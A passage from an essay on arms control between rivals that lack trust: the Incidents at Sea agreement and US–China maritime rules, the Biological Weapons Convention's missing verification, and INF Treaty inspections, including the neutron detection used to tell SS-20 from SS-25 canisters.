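- Each side gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- The navies pass information about incidents through their attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals, and delegations meet every year to review the agreement.

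A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships. According to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the agreement left out encounters between submarines because the United States insisted on it.

The Soviets had wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The Americans refused, and the Soviets gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question. In a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Moss argues that radar, satellite positioning and cameras now make fixed distances practical. Fixed distances would be easier to check than a duty to stay "well clear", but a pilot would also know exactly how close he could come without breaking a rule.

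Unlike a test ban, the agreement needed no inspectors, because the victim of a violation usually saw it happen. But the victim could not see the reason for it. A low pass might come from a reckless pilot, an order to harass, or the start of an attack. The signals and the attaché channel let each navy ask for an explanation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model suggests that rivals need this kind of help after a misperception.

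### How far incidents fell

According to Pedrozo, incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo took these figures from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral. Numbers this round are probably estimates, but John Lehman, then secretary of the navy, also said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

The agreement does not explain the whole decline. Incidents had already dropped markedly from late 1968 through 1969, before rising again in 1970. Redden and Saunders think that American statements of concern helped cause the earlier drop. If McVadon's figure of 100 describes an unusually bad year, some of the decline after 1972 would have happened anyway. Relations between the superpowers were also improving, and the two leaders signed their first limits on nuclear missiles at the same summit.

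Later crises provide a better test of the agreement. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended what was left of the thaw, but Lehman still reported low numbers of incidents in 1985, so better relations cannot fully explain them. Fear of escalation cannot fully explain them either, because it had not prevented the collisions of the 1960s. Better relations and fear of escalation probably both helped to produce the agreement, which then helped to keep the numbers down when relations soured.

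### The yearly meeting in bad years

Naval officers ran the agreement, and the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) counts this among the reasons for its success. Before the first review, in May 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told the American delegation not to boast, not to look for secrets, and to accept that the Russians could be right. Winkler (2016) recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie* that the Soviet delegation's luggage then went missing on the way to Washington. For reasons he never understood, Weinel told the Soviet admiral that the Americans had not finished searching it. The admiral spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel's honesty.

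The review meetings became more difficult after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around the Harlan County, a US ship observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new negotiation. Cifrino added that the review existed to deal with violations, and that the United States now had some to raise. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that this argument prevailed. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish entertainment outside the capital. Their hosts were somewhat hurt and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded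 Afghanistan.

The reviews of 1981 to 1983 were cordial, though just as frugal. One Soviet delegation's outings included a trip to a home and garden store in Virginia. After the 1983 review, Lehman told reporters that when the Americans had raised patterns of Soviet harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers in response to Soviet complaints.

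On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner west of Sakhalin. Soviet ships tried to interfere with the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure, and the harassment stopped. At the 1984 review, an American admiral found the Soviets very open about their conduct and anxious to restore confidence. After a Soviet sentry killed an American major in East Germany, the United States postponed the 1985 review from May to November, the longest delay of the decade.

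The Soviet Navy had its own reason to protect the agreement. It was the only Soviet service with a formal relationship with an American counterpart, which gave it prestige at home. Keeping the reviews private also helped. In a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler recalls that the Americans had a stamp for review papers reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". At one meeting in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and promised to punish him. Such an admission is better evidence of good faith than silent compliance, but it was evidence about the navy, and the Americans could infer little from it about what the Soviet leadership would do in Europe or Afghanistan.

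### The Black Sea collisions

On 12 February 1988 two American warships, the Yorktown and the Caron, entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea. The United States was asserting a right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross a country's coastal waters if they do nothing threatening. Moscow disputed that the right applied there, and two Soviet ships deliberately rammed the American ships.

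The 1972 agreement covered only the high seas, so it offered no clear rule for this encounter, but the two navies discussed it at their annual review that summer. A Soviet admiral called the American operations "unnecessarily provocative", and the American representative, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. The dispute ended only when the two sides agreed on the law in September 1989, at Jackson Hole in Wyoming, where the Soviet Union accepted the right of innocent passage. In return, according to McKinney, Washington tacitly stopped making a show of using it.

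The agreement remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved, but it did not always restrain Russian pilots. The US Navy broke off regular contact with Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014 but kept the yearly review, as Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reports. In 2016 Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low past the destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic, and in 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane. The two navies still met in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

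### Similar rules between the United States and China

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It provided for yearly consultations like those under the 1972 agreement, but the American side kept "incidents at sea" out of the title because the phrase recalled the Cold War. The text lacked detailed rules of manoeuvre. American officers wanted to use the meetings to work out safety procedures, while the Chinese side wanted to discuss broader political and military questions.

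On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held its crew for eleven days. Redden and Saunders report that military contacts then stopped for more than a year, although the two sides held a special meeting under the 1998 agreement that September.

The missing rules came in 2014. In April, 21 Pacific navies meeting in Qingdao confirmed a voluntary code of signals for unplanned encounters. In November, the American and Chinese defence ministers signed a memorandum on rules of behaviour, including the 1972 agreement's ban on simulated attacks. One part is titled "Rules for Establishing Mutual Trust at Sea". The ministries added rules for encounters between aircraft ten months later.

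Dangerous encounters continued. The Center for Maritime Strategy, an American think tank, says Chinese forces acted unsafely towards an American patrol plane over the South China Sea and the destroyer Chung-Hoon in the Taiwan Strait, and that neither incident would have happened if they had followed the rules. China has also repeatedly broken off military contacts, usually over American dealings with Taiwan. In November 2023 Xi Jinping promised Joe Biden to reopen them.

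### Why the same rules worked less well

One explanation is that the Soviet navy was roughly equal to the American one, while China's was much weaker. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996) reports that in March 1971 the head of the US Navy, Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, told senators his navy would lose a conventional war with the Soviet fleet. Zumwalt was speaking to the committee that controlled the navy's money, so he had a reason to exaggerate. In 2012 Pedrozo opposed a similar agreement with China partly because it would treat a fleet with no aircraft carriers as an equal. But China has since built a far stronger navy, and in 2023 one of its fighters still flew dangerously close to an American bomber.

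Equality in surveillance fits the evidence better. By 1970 Soviet ships and planes were gathering intelligence off both American coasts, and the Americans could harass them in return, so each side had something to lose. In 2012 China had little comparable surveillance to protect. In a Brookings Institution essay, Doshi (2020) expected this to change as Chinese forces operated more widely. If so, safety rules should gradually become more useful to Beijing.

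Professional respect between officers helped the 1972 agreement, but it is only a limited explanation. The American and Soviet navies had been ramming each other a few years earlier, so much of the respect may have grown out of the agreement. Many encounters between the United States and China did not involve navies. In March 2009 three Chinese government vessels and two cargo ships harassed the American surveillance ship Impeccable, and the cargo ships tried to snag its towed listening cable. Cooperation with the Americans brought the Soviet Navy prestige, whereas confrontation brings China's navy public support and money at home. The United States and China also now tend to publicise each other's misconduct, which makes a private admission unlikely.

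The disagreement over which waters are open matters more. Under the UN law of the sea, a coastal state controls the fish, oil and other resources in an exclusive economic zone that can reach 200 nautical miles from shore. The United States and most other countries hold that foreign militaries may operate freely there, but China claims a right to restrict them. Most of the dangerous encounters happen in or near China's zone, while American and Chinese ships hunting pirates in the Gulf of Aden behaved professionally towards each other. The navies and their officers were the same in both places, so neither a gap in strength nor a lack of respect can explain the difference in behaviour. The Black Sea collisions also happened where the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the law.

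In the Gulf of Aden, China also had no close American surveillance of its coast to obstruct. Redden and Saunders argue that China deliberately makes such surveillance risky, hoping the Americans will do less of it. Some invented numbers show why China would then not want a safety rule. Suppose that a surveillance flight is worth 10 to the United States and a collision would be a loss of 500. If the chance of a collision is 1 in 100, the flight is still worth 10 − 5, or 5. If Chinese pilots raise the chance to 3 in 100, the flight is worth 10 − 15, or −5, and a government that counts only these gains and losses will cancel it. A rule that cuts the risk to 1 in 1,000 makes the flight worth 9.5, so the Americans gain and China gives up its means of pressure.

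A Chinese officer came close to saying this when he or she told Americans in a dialogue that "we care about national security more" than about the safety of personnel. Still, most accounts of Chinese motives come from American officers and analysts. The policy has not stopped the flights. Most interceptions pass without trouble, which suggests that Chinese pilots follow the rules unless they have a reason not to.

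Winkler offers a different explanation, that the 1972 agreement bound whole governments while the agreements with China bind only defence ministries. A higher-level signature might make it harder for Beijing to suspend meetings. It would do less to prevent interceptions if, as the American admiral Samuel Paparo believes, Chinese leaders have ordered their forces to be more aggressive. McKinney's suggestion, a bargain like the one at Jackson Hole, comes closer to addressing the cause. China would acknowledge some rights at sea, and the United States would quietly demonstrate them less often.

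### The memorandum announced in 2026

In September 2026 Xi visited Donald Trump in Washington, and the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Chinese statement gave little detail, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. At the summit, the two countries also planned a separate channel on AI incidents.

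Officials from both militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed further channels for managing a crisis, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The memorandum was still under negotiation in mid-November. The Russian magazine Profil, in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing it. The 1998 agreement remained in operation, and at its yearly session in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November the two sides reviewed how they had applied the 2014 rules, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

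A memorandum on crisis communication requires less of China than a safety rule does, because Beijing can answer a call after a collision without accepting that the American plane had any right to be there. Both governments gain if the call prevents a war. The International Crisis Group thinks that existing channels of this kind have already helped stability and that the two sides should use them better. But China has tended to break off contact during disputes, when a channel is most useful. In 1980 Cifrino persuaded the Pentagon to keep the yearly meeting by arguing that a dispute was the reason to hold it. Neither Xinhua nor the Associated Press mentions any commitment in the new memorandum to keep talking during a dispute.

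## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972, about six weeks before the naval agreement, and took effect in 1975. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, calls it the first arms control agreement to ban an entire class of weapons. It gave nobody a right to inspect, even though a government can break the ban in a closed room that no rival ever enters. Violations of the naval agreement were easier to detect, because a captain whose ship was nearly rammed knew at once that the other navy had broken the rules.

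### An offence defined by purpose

In Article I, as published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article does not list forbidden germs. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb.

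A ban on the materials would have stopped a good deal of medicine, because vaccine makers and weapon makers use the same microbes and fermenters. A fixed list would also have missed anything scientists had yet to discover or create. For this reason, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) counts the general wording among the convention's main strengths. The drawback is that an inspector who finds anthrax still has to work out what it is for.

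In the 1990s, during talks on strengthening the convention, Russia proposed that a site holding less than a set amount of a germ should count as innocent. Russia also wanted definitions of more than a dozen terms, and an angry Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention only because it didn't know what the words meant. Ward, deputy head of the American delegation, suspected that Russia wanted legal cover for a continuing weapons programme. Quantity is a poor test. By Ward's account, a few kilograms could sicken or kill many thousands of people, and a state can grow that much from a starter culture within days.

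### Why the treaty had no inspectors

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, and its early drafts let the UN Secretary-General investigate some alleged breaches. The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons until March 1971, when it accepted a separate one. American and Soviet negotiators then rewrote the draft between themselves. Sims (2001), in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*, reports that they removed the Secretary-General's role, the explicit ban on using the weapons and every mention of research. Sims thinks Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted almost any biological treaty finished quickly, to clear the way for the final talks on limiting nuclear missiles. When the two superpowers presented identical drafts in August, no other Western government would at first co-sponsor the American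 one.

A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), China, Britain and France each have a veto. Alva Myrdal of Sweden led a failed attempt to exempt fact-finding from the veto. The General Assembly approved the convention by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, according to Tuzmukhamedov.

American haste is only part of the explanation. ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* recounts that Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and decided to destroy the American stockpile whether or not other countries followed. The United States would therefore have had no such weapons even without a treaty, so Soviet cheating would leave it little worse off than having no treaty. In the notation of the first section, *L* was close to zero, so Washington could sign with almost no trust in Moscow. The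 Soviet signature was also poor evidence of good intentions, because a government that meant to cheat gave up nothing by signing a ban that nobody could check.

### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme soon after signing the convention. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. It did some civilian work, but its institutes also developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme.

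In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed an illegal trade in contaminated meat. The Americans doubted this because defectors described anthrax of the lungs, which people get by inhaling spores, while bad meat causes anthrax of the gut. Washington raised the matter with Moscow three times under the convention's article on consultation and received the same answer. Sims faults the Americans for never calling a meeting of all the parties, a procedure the parties had agreed on in 1980. Such a meeting would have put more pressure on Moscow, but the parties still could not have sent anyone to Sverdlovsk.

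Some respected Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible for years. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it. Meselson's team went to the city, mapped where the victims had been, and reported in 1994 that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military facility.

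### The visits of the 1990s

In January 1991 American and British experts toured four Biopreparat institutes, and in December a Soviet team toured four American sites. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy head, was on the Soviet team. He later wrote that the tour convinced him the Americans had no weapons programme, but that officials in Moscow still wanted a report that one existed.

In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to open their non-military biological sites to one another at any time, with military sites to follow. More visits took place in 1993 and 1994, including Russian visits to plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The visits stopped after the three governments failed to agree on terms for the military sites, which the Americans and British most wanted to see.

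In the joint nuclear tests of 1988, both teams could measure the yield with a cable, but visitors to a biological plant had nothing comparable to measure. Suppose a team's trust, meaning the probability it assigns to a government being well-meaning, starts at 0.4. Suppose also that large fermenters and sealed rooms make a site look suspicious 50 per cent of the time if the government is well-meaning and 60 per cent of the time if it is hostile. A suspicious-looking site then lowers trust to 0.36 and an innocent-looking one raises it to 0.45, so a visit changes trust little either way. A refusal to open military sites can change it far more. If a hostile government is three times as likely as a well-meaning one to refuse, a refusal lowers trust from 0.4 to 0.18.

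Yeltsin's admission gave the Americans and British an unusually good reason to trust Moscow. But during the talks later in the 1990s, when an American delegate mentioned Sverdlovsk as an outbreak that inspectors ought to be able to investigate, the Russian delegation answered that the cause was tainted meat. American reports to Congress kept raising doubts about Russian compliance throughout the decade.

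### The protocol that the United States rejected

Those talks were about a protocol, a legally binding addition to the convention. The first Bush administration had blocked negotiations in 1991 because it thought no international body could verify the ban. The Clinton administration shared this doubt but believed more openness might still deter cheats, and the talks began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a compromise text. States would declare their most relevant sites, inspectors would visit a random selection, and any party could ask for an investigation of a suspected breach.

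On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the draft protocol even with changes. His *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) argued that inspectors would miss cheats, because the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of potentially relevant sites and the list kept changing. Suppose a country has 10,000 such sites and declares 50, and inspectors visit five of those 50 each year. A weapons programme hidden at random in one of the 10,000 has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a visit in any year. Mahley also thought that inspectors who did visit the right site would find almost nothing useful.

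He also argued that visits would harm sites that were obeying the ban. A factory's layout can reveal how a company keeps its costs down, and its capacity how much the company expects to sell. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, so it had the most defence secrets to lose. The text allowed a site to withhold sensitive information, but a hostile government could then call that suspicious, and the site could clear itself only by revealing the secret.

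Pearson and colleagues replied that the text deliberately covered only the most relevant sites. Surveys by other governments had found 30 to 50 such sites in Canada, 40 in Italy and 50 in the five Nordic countries combined. If a weapons programme has to use one of the 50 declared sites in the example above, its annual chance of a visit rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10. But Ward pointed out that a programme might need only a single room, and a careful cheat would choose an undeclared one. Mahley's objection is therefore strong for a small programme but much weaker for one the size of Biopreparat, which had many institutes and large plants.

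Pearson and colleagues also complained that Washington had compared the protocol with perfect verification instead of with the convention alone, under which governments had to rely on press reports and on intelligence estimates that tend to assume the worst. The biological weapons expert Barbara Hatch Rosenberg told Congress that the protocol protected confidential information better than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had already joined and which covers many of the same sites. This answers the concerns of drug companies better than those of biodefence laboratories. Rosenberg added that most of the weaknesses in the protocol's inspection rules resulted from US requests.

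Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks, which would have covered cases like Sverdlovsk. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on grounds of national security, while Iran and others wanted an end to Western export controls. But Pearson and colleagues report that by 24 July speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 governments taking part had backed Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision. Governments could do that more easily than they could accept the text itself, and Sims, who wanted the protocol, had warned in June that Russia and China were unlikely to sign without the United States. Forty or fifty friendly states might have agreed on a protocol that year, but the main rivals probably would not have joined.

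The talks ended without agreement in the early hours of 18 August (Rissanen 2001, *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*). In December the parties suspended their five-yearly review conference because they disagreed over whether the negotiating group should continue.

### Yearly declarations and peer visits

The parties were left with a confidence-building measure that they had adopted in 1986 and extended in 1991. Each year they are supposed to report on their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease, but in practice reporting is voluntary and no one is responsible for checking the declarations. For most of the measure's history, fewer than half of the parties filed in a given year, and the share has only recently reached roughly half. Some states don't file because they lack staff, not because they are unwilling. *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce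 the Biological Weapons Convention* (Saric, Invernizzi et al., 2025) describes how Kenya consulted 37 institutions to prepare its report with Swiss and South African help, and how Botswana filed for the first time in 2022 and now helps its neighbours.

Several governments have invited foreign experts to look at their laboratories and regulations. France held the first of these peer visits in 2013. In 2018 Georgia hosted a visit to the Lugar Center, an American-funded laboratory near Tbilisi that Russia had accused of weapons work. Experts from many countries came, but Russia declined its invitation. Peer visits have mostly brought together states that were already on good terms.

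Russia has since made similar accusations, which Saric and colleagues call disinformation, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. In 2022 Russia took the accusations to the Security Council, the first use of the convention's complaint procedure. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

### What the ban did without trust

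The convention does not seem to have made the superpowers trust each other more. Between 1975 and 1979 it probably hid the lack of trust, because other governments could regard biological weapons as a closed subject while the Soviet programme grew. The distrust has been open since the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979.

The ban did have some effect. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings for two decades, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons never spread as widely as many people feared, and that the convention deserves much of the credit. Armies had other reasons to avoid them, because germs act slowly and can infect the side that uses them. But the ban set a standard that even its violators profess to accept. The Soviet government went to great trouble to disguise its programme, and although Russia and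 the United States still accuse each other of breaking the ban, neither claims a right to the weapons. The ban also left a state that complied with no accepted way to clear its name, as Georgia found when the country accusing it did not send anyone.

### The working group and the American AI proposal

In 2022 the parties agreed to discuss verification for the first time in 21 years, and they set up a working group to do so. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists the group's seven topics, which include compliance and verification, transparency and scientific developments. Every decision needs consensus. By the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the final report's text, but they can withdraw that agreement if they fail to agree on the whole. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected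 in recent sessions. The Americans questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification.

They also proposed deleting a sentence about the Tianjin guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct. Researchers at Tianjin University in China had written them with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University in the United States. China had earlier wanted the group to endorse the guidelines. It now said it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge", and the Chinese and US governments could not agree on the wording.

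On verification, the draft would mainly create another working group to develop measures that might or might not be binding. Its plan for scientific review is further along. Independent experts would assess new developments in biology and report to the parties every year. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress on this in August. Like the seismologists' group of the 1970s and 1980s, the experts would study the science without judging whether any state was cheating. This should make the plan easier for rivals to accept. The reviews could give them a shared view of what has become possible in biology, but would not show what any state is doing.

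The group's last session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish its work. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that they still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

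On 23 September 2025, Donald Trump surprised the UN General Assembly when he said that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, saw a political opportunity. A disarmament specialist who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years was sceptical, and reported in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) that he had found no published plan behind the speech. On 15 December 2025, the American under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno came to Geneva to explain the proposal. He suggested that AI could help states fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification only in his last paragraph and did not mention AI there.

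Software might help with one of Mahley's objections by tracking tens of thousands of changing sites and comparing what states declare with what their scientists publish and buy. But it would still have to infer purpose from materials that have both medical and military uses. Rivals would also have to accept its findings. In 1959, Moscow dismissed American seismic data partly because they came from American instruments. At the Geneva event, someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how to keep confidence in AI-assisted verification from eroding, and the American officials sidestepped the question.

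## Inspecting missiles: the INF and START treaties

In December 1987, three years before Western experts first toured Biopreparat's institutes, the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to let American officers inspect its missile bases. The treaty banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). It did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft.

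Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December. When Reagan quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify", Gorbachev told him, "You repeat that at every meeting," and Reagan answered that he liked it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Historic Missile Treaty Signed*. The writer Suzanne Massie had taught him the phrase shortly before he met Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986, according to the Wilson Center's *Reagan's Evolving Views of Russians and their Relevance Today*. A government that fully trusted its rival would have little need to verify anything, but the American inspectors started from distrust. Colonel George Connell, who commanded a team at a Soviet factory, told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical" and that the Soviets had to prove him wrong.

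### How the inspections worked

American negotiators had been asking for on-site inspection for more than thirty years, and had rarely got it. Harahan (1993), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official American history, mentions one recent exception, a 1986 agreement that let 35 states inspect one another's large military exercises. Those states carried out five inspections in 1987, whereas the INF Treaty gave the two superpowers the right to more than 340 in its first full year.

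The governments began by exchanging lists of their missiles, launchers and sites, with map coordinates. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* lists 101 cruise missiles and 29 launchers at Greenham Common, an air base in England, and locates the base to within about 30 metres. The lists also gave the size and weight of each type of missile. One team from each country picked samples at random and measured them, so that later inspectors had reliable dimensions.

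Each side then checked the other's lists through baseline inspections. For 60 days from 1 July 1988, teams of up to ten people visited the declared sites and counted what was there. The Americans made 114 inspections in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the Soviets made 31 in the United States and Western Europe. Together they recorded 7,681 items. Tamara McKenna, a Coast Guard linguist who went on 34 inspections, said in an interview published by the Federation of American Scientists that she had expected more formality and was surprised that the Soviets went out of their way to show the teams everything.

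The two sides then destroyed the missiles in front of each other's inspectors. The Soviet Union had to give up 1,000 more than the United States:

| American missiles | Number | Soviet missiles | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGM-109G cruise missile | 443 | SS-12 | 718 |
| Pershing II | 234 | SS-20 | 654 |
| Pershing IA | 169 | SS-23 | 239 |
| | | SS-4 | 149 |
| | | SSC-X-4 cruise missile | 80 |
| | | SS-5 | 6 |
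| Total | 846 | Total | 1,846 |

Soviet crews blew up most of the SS-20s, while the Americans burned out their Pershing motors on the ground. Each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them, as the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Elimination Inspections* describes. The last SS-20s were blown up at Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, on 12 May 1991. Before destroying a missile, crews removed the nuclear device and the guidance parts, which the owner kept, so the treaty eliminated missiles but not their warheads.

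Each side could also carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and both used all 60. A team landed at an agreed airport and only then named the site it wanted to see. The hosts had nine hours to take the team there, and it could normally stay for 24 hours.

The INF Treaty also let each country keep up to 30 inspectors outside a factory gate in the other. The Soviets watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Between 400 and 500 vehicles left it in a typical week, and the inspectors used a tape measure on any big enough to hold the missile's first stage. The Americans watched the plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, which had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling permitted missiles. They wanted to X-ray the railcars leaving the plant, but after a year the scanner was still not working. In March 1990, during a dispute over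 scanning, a railcar carrying an intercontinental missile left the plant. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point in the treaty's history.

The scanners had to show enough to identify a missile without revealing much else about it, so the two governments specified how sharp the images could be. The American scanner at Votkinsk had a nominal resolution of 7.2 millimetres, and the planned Soviet scanner at Magna could resolve nothing finer than 10 millimetres.

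Inspectors could visit only the places that the other side had declared, so they would not have found a missile hidden in an undeclared warehouse. While the Senate was considering the treaty, *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, an article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that the treaty's supporters had oversold inspection for political reasons. The criticism was fair for hidden missiles, which Washington had to look for with satellites and other intelligence. But a hidden missile is of limited use to an army that can't test it or train with it. With the factory under watch and the known missiles gone, a Soviet government that wanted to cheat would have had to run a separate secret force.

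### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The treaty allowed the SS-25, a missile with a range of 10,500 kilometres, and the Soviets planned to convert some of their SS-20 bases to house it. Both missiles travelled on large trucks inside sealed canisters. American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. The Soviets didn't want Americans looking inside every canister, because the SS-25 was one of their newest weapons.

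The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one. Plutonium in a warhead constantly emits neutrons, which can pass through the wall of a canister, so three warheads should emit more neutrons than one, and in a different pattern.

Plutonium also gives off gamma rays, but their energies can reveal what a warhead contains and how its parts are arranged. According to the Department of Energy's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation Technologies* (1993), nobody thought any gamma-ray detector would be acceptable. Even proposals to scramble the gamma data met with scepticism, because the other side might unscramble it. The two governments chose a neutron detector that could not measure energy. It consisted of tubes of helium-3 gas surrounded by polyethylene. The plastic slows the neutrons, and the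 gas captures some of them and produces an electrical pulse for each one. By then a neutron has lost most of its original energy, so an inspector learns little beyond the number of neutrons detected.

The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed in December 1989, sets out the procedure:

1. The Soviets presented nine canisters of each type, and the Americans chose two of each. Soviet staff took readings at 57 points on a half-metre grid under the front end of each canister, and at other points above and beside it, while the Americans watched. The Soviets then opened one SS-20 canister and one SS-25 canister, again of the Americans' choosing, to show that the right missile was inside. These readings became the benchmark.
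2. At a converted base, the inspectors chose up to ten of the same grid points, and up to four more along the top of the canister. They needed two readings at each point, and a third if the first two differed by more than 30 per cent.
3. If every reading was within 50 per cent of the SS-25 benchmark, the missile counted as permitted. If any reading was not, the Soviets had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, the Americans then picked one canister at the base, and the Soviets had to open it.

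If the benchmark at a given point is 100 counts, anything from 50 to 150 passes. Three similar warheads would give roughly 300, so even a crude test can tell the two missiles apart. A false alarm does little harm, because the Soviets can settle it by opening the canister. In the 1980s dispute over test yields, neither side could look at the bomb, so an ambiguous reading led to a public accusation.

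A cheat might have surrounded an SS-20's warheads with enough plastic to lower the neutron count. Opening a canister at random guarded against this. If one of nine canisters at a base held a disguised SS-20, the inspectors had a 1 in 9 chance of opening it on each visit, and about an even chance of opening it at least once in six visits.

The Americans could also have built the detector to record more than they admitted, and the Soviets could have adjusted it to record less. So the Americans had to bring three detectors. The Soviets chose one to buy and had 30 days to study it. The other two stayed in sealed containers in a store that neither side could open alone.

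The neutron method did reveal a little about the SS-25 warhead. The Americans learned roughly how many neutrons it emits, from which they could probably infer something about its plutonium. Moscow evidently accepted this in exchange for keeping most of its canisters shut.

### What Gorbachev's concessions showed

For decades the Soviet Union had treated foreign inspectors as spies. By July 1987 it had accepted in principle data exchanges, witnessed destruction of missiles and on-site inspections, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021). It also accepted cuts that fell much more heavily on its own forces, and opened 130 sites to inspection, while the United States opened 31.

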